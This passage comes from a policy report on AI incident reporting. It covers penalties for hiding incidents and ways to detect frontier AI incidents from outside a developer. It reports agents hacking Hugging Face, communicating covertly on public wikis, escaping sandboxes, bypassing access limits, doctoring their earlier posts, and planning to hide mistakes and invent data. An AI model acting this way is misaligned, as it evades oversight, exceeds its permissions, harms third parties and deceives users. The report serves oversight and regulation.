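At the sensitive setting in the example above, a single developer would send about 10,000 notices a month, nearly all of them false alarms. No regulator could investigate each one, but software could count them and staff could read a random sample, much as AFMA's analysts check a tenth of hauls. The developer could keep the full transcripts in write-once storage until the regulator asked for one.

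This arrangement would be better than sending everything or relying on the developer's judgement alone, though nobody has tested it on AI companies. The notice would record when the company's systems first detected something wrong, which would help establish when SB 53's 15 days began in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion. The developer should still file its own report to explain the event and assess the danger.

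## Penalties and prosecutions for concealing incidents

Most regimes leave the decision to report with the company and rely on penalties to make failing to report the worse option. To penalise a missing report, a regulator usually has to prove that the company had a duty to report the event, knew about it, and did not file on time. A criminal case usually also requires proof of intent.

Knowledge is often the hardest element to prove, but some laws make proving it easier. American sellers of consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately when they learn of a potentially dangerous defect. For a civil fine, the law treats a company as knowing whatever a reasonable person taking due care would have known. To send somebody to prison, prosecutors must prove that the violation was knowing and wilful.

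Medical device law is stricter. If a manufacturer fails to file a required report, the device counts as misbranded, and shipping a misbranded device is a misdemeanour even if nobody meant to break the law. Shipping one with intent to defraud or mislead is a felony.

Lying to a regulator is a different offence from failing to report an incident. US federal law makes it a crime to obstruct a pending agency proceeding or to falsify a record to influence an investigation. Neither crime depends on an incident-reporting rule, so a person can be guilty of hiding an event that they were not required to report. It is also easier to prove that someone falsified a document than that they failed to report an incident.

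### Five cases and how they came to light

| Case | How the concealment came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Endovascular Technologies | Employees wrote to the FDA anonymously | Guilty plea to ten felonies in June 2003; $92.4 million in criminal and civil payments |
| Olympus | Patients in several hospitals caught infections | Guilty plea in December 2018; $85 million in fines and forfeiture |
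| Joseph Sullivan of Uber | New management looked into the breach | Convicted in October 2022; three years' probation and a $50,000 fine |
| Gree | Dehumidifiers caught fire, and the companies eventually reported | $91 million from the companies in 2021; 38 and 40 months in prison for two executives in 2025 |
| Cruise | Regulators learned what the full crash video showed | $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024; $500,000 criminal fine that November |

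Sullivan was Uber's security chief while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier data breach at the company. In November 2016, ten days after he testified to the FTC, hackers told him they had found a way into Uber's data. They had copied records of about 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who find security flaws, and the hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber told the FTC and the public about the breach only a year later, after a new chief executive had arrived.

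The jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing somebody else's crime. For misprision, prosecutors had to prove that the hackers had committed a felony and that Sullivan knew about it, did not tell the authorities, and took some active step to hide it beyond staying silent. On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected this argument in March 2025 and upheld both convictions.

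Prosecutors did not charge Sullivan under a breach notification law. If the FTC had not been investigating Uber and he had done no more than stay silent, he would probably not have committed either crime. The duty to notify customers fell on Uber, which paid $148 million in 2018 to settle the states' claims.

Endovascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, sold a graft for repairing weakened arteries. Between 1999 and 2001, it reported 172 malfunctions and similar events and failed to report another 2,628, including 12 deaths, according to the Justice Department's account of the plea. Its reporting fraction was about 6%. The company also admitted making false statements to the FDA.

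Olympus had far fewer missing reports. It pleaded guilty to three misdemeanours for failing to file required information in 2012 and 2013 about infections linked to its duodenoscopes, flexible tubes that doctors pass down the throat to treat the bile ducts. An executive responsible for its regulatory filings also pleaded guilty. Because the charges were misdemeanours, prosecutors did not need to prove that anyone intended to deceive the FDA.

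The size of a penalty has little to do with the number of missing reports. Olympus paid about $28 million per missing report, Endovascular about $35,000, and Honda about $20,000 in its settlement for missing death and injury reports. These averages are rough because Endovascular's payment also settled civil claims.

Simon Chu and Charley Loh ran American companies that sold dehumidifiers made by Gree, a Chinese manufacturer. According to the Justice Department, they knew by September 2012 that the machines could catch fire, but kept selling them for at least six months before telling the CPSC. Because the companies did eventually report, the main question at trial was what the two men had known and when. In 2023 a jury acquitted them of fraud but convicted them of failing to report, making them the first individuals convicted of that crime under the consumer product safety law.

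In October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but its written reports did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired found that more than 100 employees had known about this before the company met regulators the day after the crash. Staff had planned to show regulators the video without describing the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it.

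California's motor vehicle department, which said it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The suspension cost Cruise far more than the fines did. In a later agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. A regulator that checked only whether companies had filed reports would have counted Cruise as compliant.

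In all five cases, insiders, injured people or other agencies seem to have raised the alarm, not a statistical check of filed reports. Regulators had rarely tried such checks, so this does not show that they are useless. The chance of exposure in these cases depended heavily on how many people knew and whether any of them would talk. The cases also include only concealments that failed, so they cannot show how often companies get away with it.

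### What the fines in the AI laws can deter

According to the law firm O'Melveny, California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

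New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would apply those limits to each day of a violation, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The bill would also require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, making it harder for executives to say they didn't know what was in them.

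The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2026. The same maximum applies if a provider responds to the Commission's request for information with incomplete or misleading information.

A company that cares only about money will report when the chance of detection times the fine exceeds the cost of reporting. If the chance of detection is 10%, a company facing SB 53's maximum fine would report only if reporting cost less than $100,000. The table repeats the calculation for the other laws, with an example turnover of $20 billion for the EU.

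| Law | Maximum fine | Reporting cost it outweighs at 10% detection | At 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed), later violation lasting 30 days | $90 million | $9 million | $45 million |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $60 million | $300 million |

These figures leave out the lawsuits and lost customers a company also faces if caught. Including them raises SB 53's $100,000 to about $111,000 ($100,000 / 0.9). But the fines in the table are maximums, and California's depend on the severity of the violation, so the fine a developer expects may be much lower.

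For a large developer, the legal work on a difficult report might cost more than $100,000, and the damage to its reputation could cost far more. Amir and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 0.7% after disclosed cyberattacks, which would be a loss of $700 million for a company worth $100 billion. Even with a 50% chance of detection, none of the fines in the table would outweigh that loss.

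However, reputation can also encourage reporting, since the fall was 3.6% for withheld attacks and only 0.7% for disclosed ones. If concealment caused the whole difference, a company that faced no fine would still do better to disclose whenever the chance of exposure was above about 20% (0.7 / 3.6). The true threshold is probably higher, because the withheld attacks were probably worse.

Follow-up audits can make a small fine more effective. Suppose a developer hides ten incidents, each with an independent 10% chance of being discovered, and the fine is $1 million per incident. If the state fines the developer only for the incidents discovered, the expected fine is $1 million, or $100,000 per hidden incident. If any discovery leads to an audit that reveals all ten, the developer has a 65% chance of paying $10 million. The expected fine is then about $6.5 million, or $650,000 per hidden incident,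 without any change in the law's maximum.

Fines on companies also don't fall on the people who decide whether to report. An executive may keep a bonus by hiding an incident while shareholders pay the fine. The sentences in the Gree case are a stronger warning to such an executive than the company's $91 million penalty, but SB 53 has no criminal penalties.

### Whether immunity works better than punishment

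Immunity is most useful when the incident itself can lead to punishment, because reporting it is then a confession. Suppose that an incident carries a penalty of $500,000, concealing it adds $1 million, and the chance of detection is 10%. Silence then costs an average of $150,000 (10% of $1.5 million), while reporting costs a certain $500,000. To make reporting cheaper through punishment alone, the regulator would have to raise the penalty for concealment above $4.5 million. Waiving the $500,000 for companies that report would also make reporting cheaper than silence, without raising any fine.

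A regulator can encourage self-reporting without waiving the whole penalty. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Kaplow and Shavell show that it can set the penalty for self-reported violations slightly below what violators could expect to pay if they stayed silent. In the example, a penalty of $140,000 would be low enough. The regulator would then have fewer violations to look for, but it needs a reasonable idea of the chance of detection to set the discount.

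Danish air traffic controllers were reluctant to report their own mistakes because they could be punished and journalists could obtain the reports. In 2001 Denmark's parliament made reports confidential and barred punishment of those who reported, except in cases such as gross negligence or sabotage. Reporting remained mandatory. Naviair, the air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an aviation industry working group.

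An increase that large almost certainly reflects more reporting rather than more mistakes. It does not show that controllers had previously reported only 15 in every 980 events, because the new scheme also encouraged reports of less serious ones. Immunity, confidentiality and publicity were introduced at the same time, so the figures do not separate their effects. The scheme protected individuals, who may fear for their careers. Companies may worry mainly about their customers or investors, and immunity from fines does not address that concern.

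Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied an American environmental programme that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The first finding may partly reflect regulators choosing facilities with more violations to disclose. Still, together the findings suggest that immunity works better when companies believe they might otherwise be caught.

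A more serious objection to harsh penalties is that they can discourage companies from looking for misconduct. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argues that if a company is liable for whatever its staff do, monitoring them deters misconduct but also produces evidence that others can use to punish the company. If the second effect is larger, higher penalties can reduce monitoring.

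Suppose a developer has 100 incidents a year, and each one that comes to light costs it $200,000 in legal fees and lost business. If good monitoring finds 80 and the developer reports them all, the cost is $16 million. If the developer does not look for incidents and outsiders notice only five, the cost is $1 million. A penalty for hiding known incidents would not change either cost.

This argument is strongest where the reporting duty begins when the company discovers an incident, as it does under SB 53. It is weaker where incidents also harm the developer, since a developer that does not monitor its agents cannot stop them from damaging its own systems. The best remedy is to penalise poor monitoring directly, or to treat companies as knowing what reasonable monitoring would have revealed, as the consumer product law does. Immunity for prompt reports would also help, if it covered only the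 failure to report and not the harm the incident caused other people.

### Enforcement against AI developers so far

By early December 2026, no government appears to have penalised anyone for failing to file an AI incident report. The known accusations under SB 53 concern other duties. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). In September the group said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including ones on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

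California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. It does not accuse OpenAI of missing an SB 53 deadline, which would be hard to argue while Cal OES maintains that the intrusion did not meet the law's threshold.

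California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the caption of his complaint does not cite SB 53. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state's unfair competition law, which the caption does cite, also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control OpenAI has admitted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be only about $200,000. It could be much larger if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled.

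Much of the complaint is about what OpenAI said or withheld. It alleges that OpenAI gave misleading assurances about its safeguards and refused to describe "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

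Proving what OpenAI knew could be difficult. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI may have concealed an incident if it ignored the signs, but not if it missed them because of poor monitoring. The independent reports by METR and Redwood Research do not settle which happened. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem.

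The lawsuit could discourage other developers from looking for incidents and counting them, because OpenAI told Bonta's office about the 80 losses of control and the complaint uses that number against it. Pusateri also said that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Immunity for voluntary reports would not necessarily have covered OpenAI's disclosure, because Bonta obtained the information during an investigation and is suing over how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public.

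California could also raise the chance of detection. Governor Gavin Newsom's November recommendations include independent testing and verification throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He has already signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. If these auditors could read incident records and raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, SB 53's existing fine would deter five times as much.

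Developers already risk prosecution if they conceal incidents from investigators, even incidents that SB 53's definitions don't require them to report. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI laboratories, and attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. An executive who deliberately hid an incident from the FTC's investigation could face the same obstruction charge as Sullivan.

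## Finding frontier AI incidents from outside the developer

An AI agent that acts on the internet leaves traces on computers that its developer does not control. A company it breaks into may have logs of the intrusion, and a website it posts on usually keeps a history of edits. Outsiders can check developers' disclosures against these traces, and in 2026 they uncovered activity by OpenAI's agents that the company had not made public.

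### Where agents leave evidence

Victims' systems hold the most direct evidence. OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 separate actions and queries on Hugging Face's systems in July, according to ThePrint. But logs help only if somebody acts on them. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that Hugging Face's security software combined the early signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not rate it as critical or alert the team on call. Hugging Face's first automated scan also found only a quarter of the secrets, such as passwords and keys, that it later recovered by copying the attackers' decoding method.

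Public software registries can also hold evidence. PBS reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that the company later found a fourth. In the most serious case, during a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. Anyone could have examined the package, but an outsider would probably have taken it for the work of a human criminal, because only Anthropic had the transcripts that identified the author.

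Sometimes a person witnesses the incident, as when a software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so anyone investigating such a case should save dated copies of the public pages early. A test can also reach a stranger's website by accident. In a case OpenAI disclosed, quoted by Willison (2026), a testing partner gave a fictional target the same name as a real web domain. The test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and the model exploited the real site.

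### How long disclosure took

The table gives dates for the main incidents of 2026 that left evidence outside the developer. The wiki's dates come from Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Most of the others come from Lemieux and Abouzeid. Anadolu Agency dated the earliest of Anthropic's incidents to April.

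| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 10–12 July | Hugging Face | 20 July, though OpenAI saw warning signs in late May | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | A wiki moderator, by 2 June | Probably by 21 June | 4 September from researchers, 5 September from OpenAI |
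| Agents probe three public data providers, two of the cases linked to OpenAI | 25 May to 21 June | Transluce, an independent laboratory, as far as is known | Unknown | By the end of September, from Transluce |
| Anthropic's models reach real systems during four tests | From April | Anthropic, searching its transcripts | By 30 July for three, later for the fourth | 30 July for three, 9 September for the fourth |
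| Agents exceed the limits of a UK government test | 25–28 July | The AI Security Institute's staff | By 4 August | 4 August |

Some of these dates are uncertain. METR (2026) puts the start of the Hugging Face attack at 11 July, a day after an agent found the exposed credentials. When OpenAI "knew" about the events that led to the attack is also debatable. According to Fortune (2026), the company discovered the agents' messages to one another in early July and tried to stop them, but the agents set up a new message board. OpenAI therefore knew before the attack that its agents were misbehaving, but connected them with the intrusion only on 20 July.

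OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion one day after making that connection. By contrast, the wiki case became public 103 days after the agents' first post there and 75 days after somebody on OpenAI's network visited the site. A 15-day deadline starting from that visit would have expired on 6 July, 60 days before the researchers published.

One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had a security team and had already announced the attack, while the wiki was a dormant hobby site. OpenAI also handled the two cases under different procedures. The incidents are too few to tell which mattered more.

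An average delay calculated from the table would probably be too short, because the table omits incidents that nobody has disclosed yet. The same problem makes recent months look complete in the medical device data. Frontier AI has no long record of past delays that could be used to correct for it.

### The German wiki

After the Hugging Face attack, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen worked with a group called the Nightingale Collective to look for other AI agents on the internet. Willison describes their method, which started from the idea that an agent permitted only to read web pages might look for sites where it could still write. They asked the AI model Kimi K3 to list kinds of software with that weakness, then used a script to probe each category, including forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked it for well-known examples, the second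 wiki program on the list was UseModWiki, which appears to be the software behind DseWiki, a German site for programmers.

DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers found about 18,000 posts by agents, roughly 17,000 of them on DseWiki and the rest on other sites. Agents made about 13,000 of the DseWiki edits in a single week in June. A moderator had deleted many of the wiki pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history and published the data.

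The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names. The number of agents may differ, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. The agents gave each other answers to timed research questions and ways around the restrictions on what they could do online. When some worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

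The researchers had several kinds of evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI, some of it weak on its own. Names such as "OpenAIResearcher" prove little, because anyone can type one. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The best evidence came from the site's visit logs. On 21 June, visitors from addresses on OpenAI's San Francisco network began browsing the wiki as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, confirming that the agents were its own.

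Outsiders could not be as sure what the agents had been asked to do. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) said that OpenAI was probably testing the agents' hacking abilities, while Willison thought it was testing web research. The messages fit Willison's explanation better, but only OpenAI had the original instructions.

The moderator had noticed the posts by 2 June, almost three weeks before the visits from OpenAI's network, and removed them as spam. The moderator did not recognize their significance, much as the doctors knew their patients had asthma but did not ask about their jobs. Cal OES accepts reports from the public, but a moderator removing spam from a German wiki is unlikely to think of reporting it to an emergency agency in California.

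### What OpenAI knew and why it stayed silent

Reuters reported on 4 September, in passages that Willison quotes, that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki incident weeks earlier. Two people familiar with the matter said the company kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some investigators at OpenAI wanted to look at such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

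OpenAI called claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation "false". It also said it could not respond to the findings beforehand because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share them, according to Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*. The denial covers only the legal team, and does not address whether other people resisted a wider inquiry or when the company first knew. The visits of 21 June suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki more than ten weeks before the public did, but not that senior managers did.

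Evidence of the incident had been on dozens of public websites since May, but no outsider recognised it until late August. Willison reasonably doubted that OpenAI had tried to cover up the incident, because the evidence was public, but a company could easily have judged that nobody would look.

OpenAI gave a different explanation in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE. It said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and described it in research publications. It saw the wiki posts as another example of behaviour it had already documented, but handled the Hugging Face attack through its security incident process because the attack had compromised the security of two companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, OpenAI also disputed that the wiki activity was hacking.

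If OpenAI's account is right, the incident went undisclosed because of how staff classified it. If Reuters' sources are right, some people at the company also preferred not to find out more. Both could be true, but California's law probably did not cover the posts, so OpenAI probably did not omit a legally required report.

It is also unclear what OpenAI had told governments. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union.

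### Further sites and public scan records

Within hours of the researchers publishing their data, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. His volunteer group, Swarmchasers, found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, many had no independent confirmation, and volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

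Some agents left traces where nobody would normally look for messages. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes almost 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages about Iowa cancer statistics on text-sharing sites. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that agents had requested one Vanderbilt University web address tens of thousands of times. The university's public statistics page logged these requests, which contained somebody's access key and the agents' queries for FBI crime data. The agents had collected keys that people had carelessly left online. The FBI data was public, so the agents had bypassed a limit on automated access rather than broken into a private database.

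Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six sets of investigators for the Reuters article *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. They could not verify every site, but all the investigators they spoke to had counted more than ten. OpenAI replied that a wider review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said the company had not contacted him.

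Transluce examined the published results of urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for threats. Lemieux and Abouzeid summarise three cases that Transluce found, dated between 25 May and 21 June, in which agents that could not get data in the normal way looked for security weaknesses in the sites that held it. In one case, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site blocked a download. Minutes later, an agent tried and failed to exploit the site, then fetched the same public file from a less protected server. Transluce linked two of the three cases to OpenAI's agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched.

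The earliest known activity by OpenAI's agents had been in May, but Transluce also found the same pattern of escalation in the scan records on 6 March, and possible agent activity in November 2025. These earlier dates are less certain because there is less other evidence to compare them with. Transluce could search the period before the known incidents only because the service had kept its old records. The FAA could have searched old radar recordings in the same way when it introduced automatic detection.

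All these searches work best on quiet sites. DseWiki usually gets about two edits a year, so 17,000 posts there are unmistakable, but a few hundred on a busy forum might pass for ordinary spam. Sites that delete their histories or require a login are even harder to check. The known sites are therefore probably more obscure, on average, than the full set of affected sites.

### Can capture-recapture estimate the number of sites?

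An analyst with two lists of sites could in principle estimate how many sites are on neither list, using the length of each list and the number of sites on both. Satter and Seetharaman's article gives two counts that look suitable. Von Arx's group had credible evidence of agents on 23 previously unreported sites, and Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had found 18. The article does not give the number of sites on both lists, so the table applies Chapman's formula to three possible overlaps.

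| Sites on both lists | Different sites found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 23 | 23 |
| 12 | 29 | 34 |
| 6 | 35 | 64 |

The two counts are therefore compatible with no unseen sites or with dozens. The investigators mostly agreed on a core set of wikis, text-sharing sites and link shorteners, which suggests that their findings overlap substantially and that the estimate of unseen sites should be low.

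Even with the exact overlap, the estimate would be unreliable, because the searches were not independent. Many investigators looked for text from the German wiki on other sites, for similar usernames, or for the same obscure research questions. Some also posted their results on social media, where other investigators could copy them. They would probably all miss a site where agents used different phrases and worked on different questions.

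Suppose agents wrote on 100 sites, but only 25 of them contain phrases from the German wiki. Two teams search for those phrases, and each finds 20 sites, with 16 in common. The simple formula gives 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, which is the correct number of sites containing the phrases but misses the other 75. A third team searching for the same phrases would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

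Mistaken finds raise the estimate. If the two lists shared 12 sites, and three of Yoon's 18 turned out to involve somebody else's agents and were not on the other list, removing those three would lower the estimate from 34 to about 29. Investigators also need to agree on what to count, since one site might have thousands of posts and another a single test edit.

A better estimate needs a source that does not depend on the phrases earlier searchers used, such as a random sample. If there were 2,000 old wikis that agents could edit, researchers could pick 200 at random and read their histories for unexplained bursts of activity. Finding agents on three would suggest about 30 affected wikis in total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 86. Companies that host many sites could narrow that interval by searching their server logs for unusual traffic from cloud addresses.

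OpenAI's own records would be even more useful. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI has said reviewing its logs of agent activity will take months and that it has been notifying dozens of third parties. If OpenAI published the list of those parties, analysts could roughly estimate how much it detects by checking what share of the sites found by outsiders were on the list. The list would have to show when and how OpenAI found each site, because including sites it learned of from outside researchers would otherwise make its own monitoring look better than it is.

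### Transcripts that users post online

People who use AI products can also supply evidence. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) studied scheming by searching X for posts in which users shared their conversations with AI systems. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want.

The researchers searched for words related to AI and scheming, and kept only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat. They then screened the posts and scored each on a nine-point scale. After removing duplicates, they counted reports that scored at least five as incidents. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,420 transcripts. In some, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work.

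The researchers included some incidents that fall short of scheming, where the behaviour was only covert or only misaligned, because these could be precursors. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, but this is not the rate at which AI systems misbehave, because the search targeted suspicious posts.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject is less likely to explain the whole rise. If people's willingness to post incidents grew in line with general discussion, a rise of about 2.9-fold (4.9 / 1.7) would remain unexplained. But more people may have been using AI agents, or using them for longer tasks. Without a measure of this use, the figures cannot show that the systems became more likely to misbehave.

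The total number of incidents is even harder to estimate. If one in 1,000 users who saw such behaviour posted a transcript that the search found, there were about 698,000 incidents, and if one in 10,000 did, there were about 7 million. Users can only post behaviour they notice, so an agent that successfully hides its actions will rarely appear in the data. Screenshots are easier to fake than shared links, but they can show agents working outside a chat window.

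The method is much faster than waiting for news reports, and a regulator could use it to spot new kinds of failure within days of a product's release. However, it would have missed the German wiki and Hugging Face cases, because the public could not see those agents' conversations.

### Incidents missing from company filings

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors in their filings about material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with public databases of AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk. They had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

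| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The 50% in the last row comes from matching kinds of risk, not individual events, and a company has no duty to tell investors about a harm that is immaterial to them, so the figure is not a share of missing reports. It also depends on how finely one divides the risks. The share that companies never disclosed falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure.

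A match can also overstate what a company disclosed. Almost half of the valid matches that the researchers checked were based on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A warning to investors that a company's AI "may cause harm" does not tell them about any particular incident.

The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. This figure is closer to a reporting fraction, but most of these events were already in the news and the companies often had no duty to report them. In their filings, the companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. This makes sense if companies disclose risks that might cost them money.

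SEC filings are therefore a poor source for counting incidents at frontier developers, and a privately held developer may not make any. They are more useful for checking individual cases. NHTSA staff noticed Honda's missing reports by comparing the reports it had submitted with a spreadsheet it had supplied for a recall. Cal OES could similarly check whether an incident that a developer describes to investors also appears in its reports to the state.

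## Checking for frontier AI incidents that only the developer can see

Some AI incidents leave no trace outside the company that built the model. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, some instances of the model wrote notes telling themselves to hide mistakes. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, one agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. No victim or website host could have noticed this, because the evidence was in OpenAI's transcripts. Outsiders have to rely on what the company discloses or get permission to read the transcripts.

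### What the published counts include

The largest figure comes from *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026). Its unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The incidents are actions by the companies' models that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing safeguards, escaping test environments, setting up message boards and trying to avoid monitoring. The count includes failed attempts, and some cases came from tests in which a company was trying to make its model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused real harm.

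This figure is a poor guide to how many legally required reports are missing, because SB 53 covers few incidents that cause no harm.

It also isn't a rate. Mills notes that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small share of bad runs adds up to a large number. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox (an isolated test environment) in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, 1 million such runs would include 15,000 attempts, but Anthropic had chosen tasks that the model could not solve without escaping.

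Smaller counts depend on what companies choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. This difference probably reflects how much each company publishes more than whose models behave worse. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

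| Count | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Mills' unnamed sources | Problematic steps by models, including failed attempts and some deliberate tests |
| More than 80 | OpenAI, according to California's lawsuit | Losses of control during testing |
| 44 | METR | Cases that METR selected from its own tests, public documents and companies |
| Six | OpenAI's September 2026 reports | Cases that the company chose to publish |

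Dividing one row by another does not give a reporting fraction, because the definitions differ and one report can cover many events. For instance, one of OpenAI's six reports covers 27 separate summaries in which a model had inserted unrelated instructions.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI released the six reports on 16 September 2026 together with a voluntary disclosure policy, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a possible incident. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

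| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, and may require notifying third parties | None |

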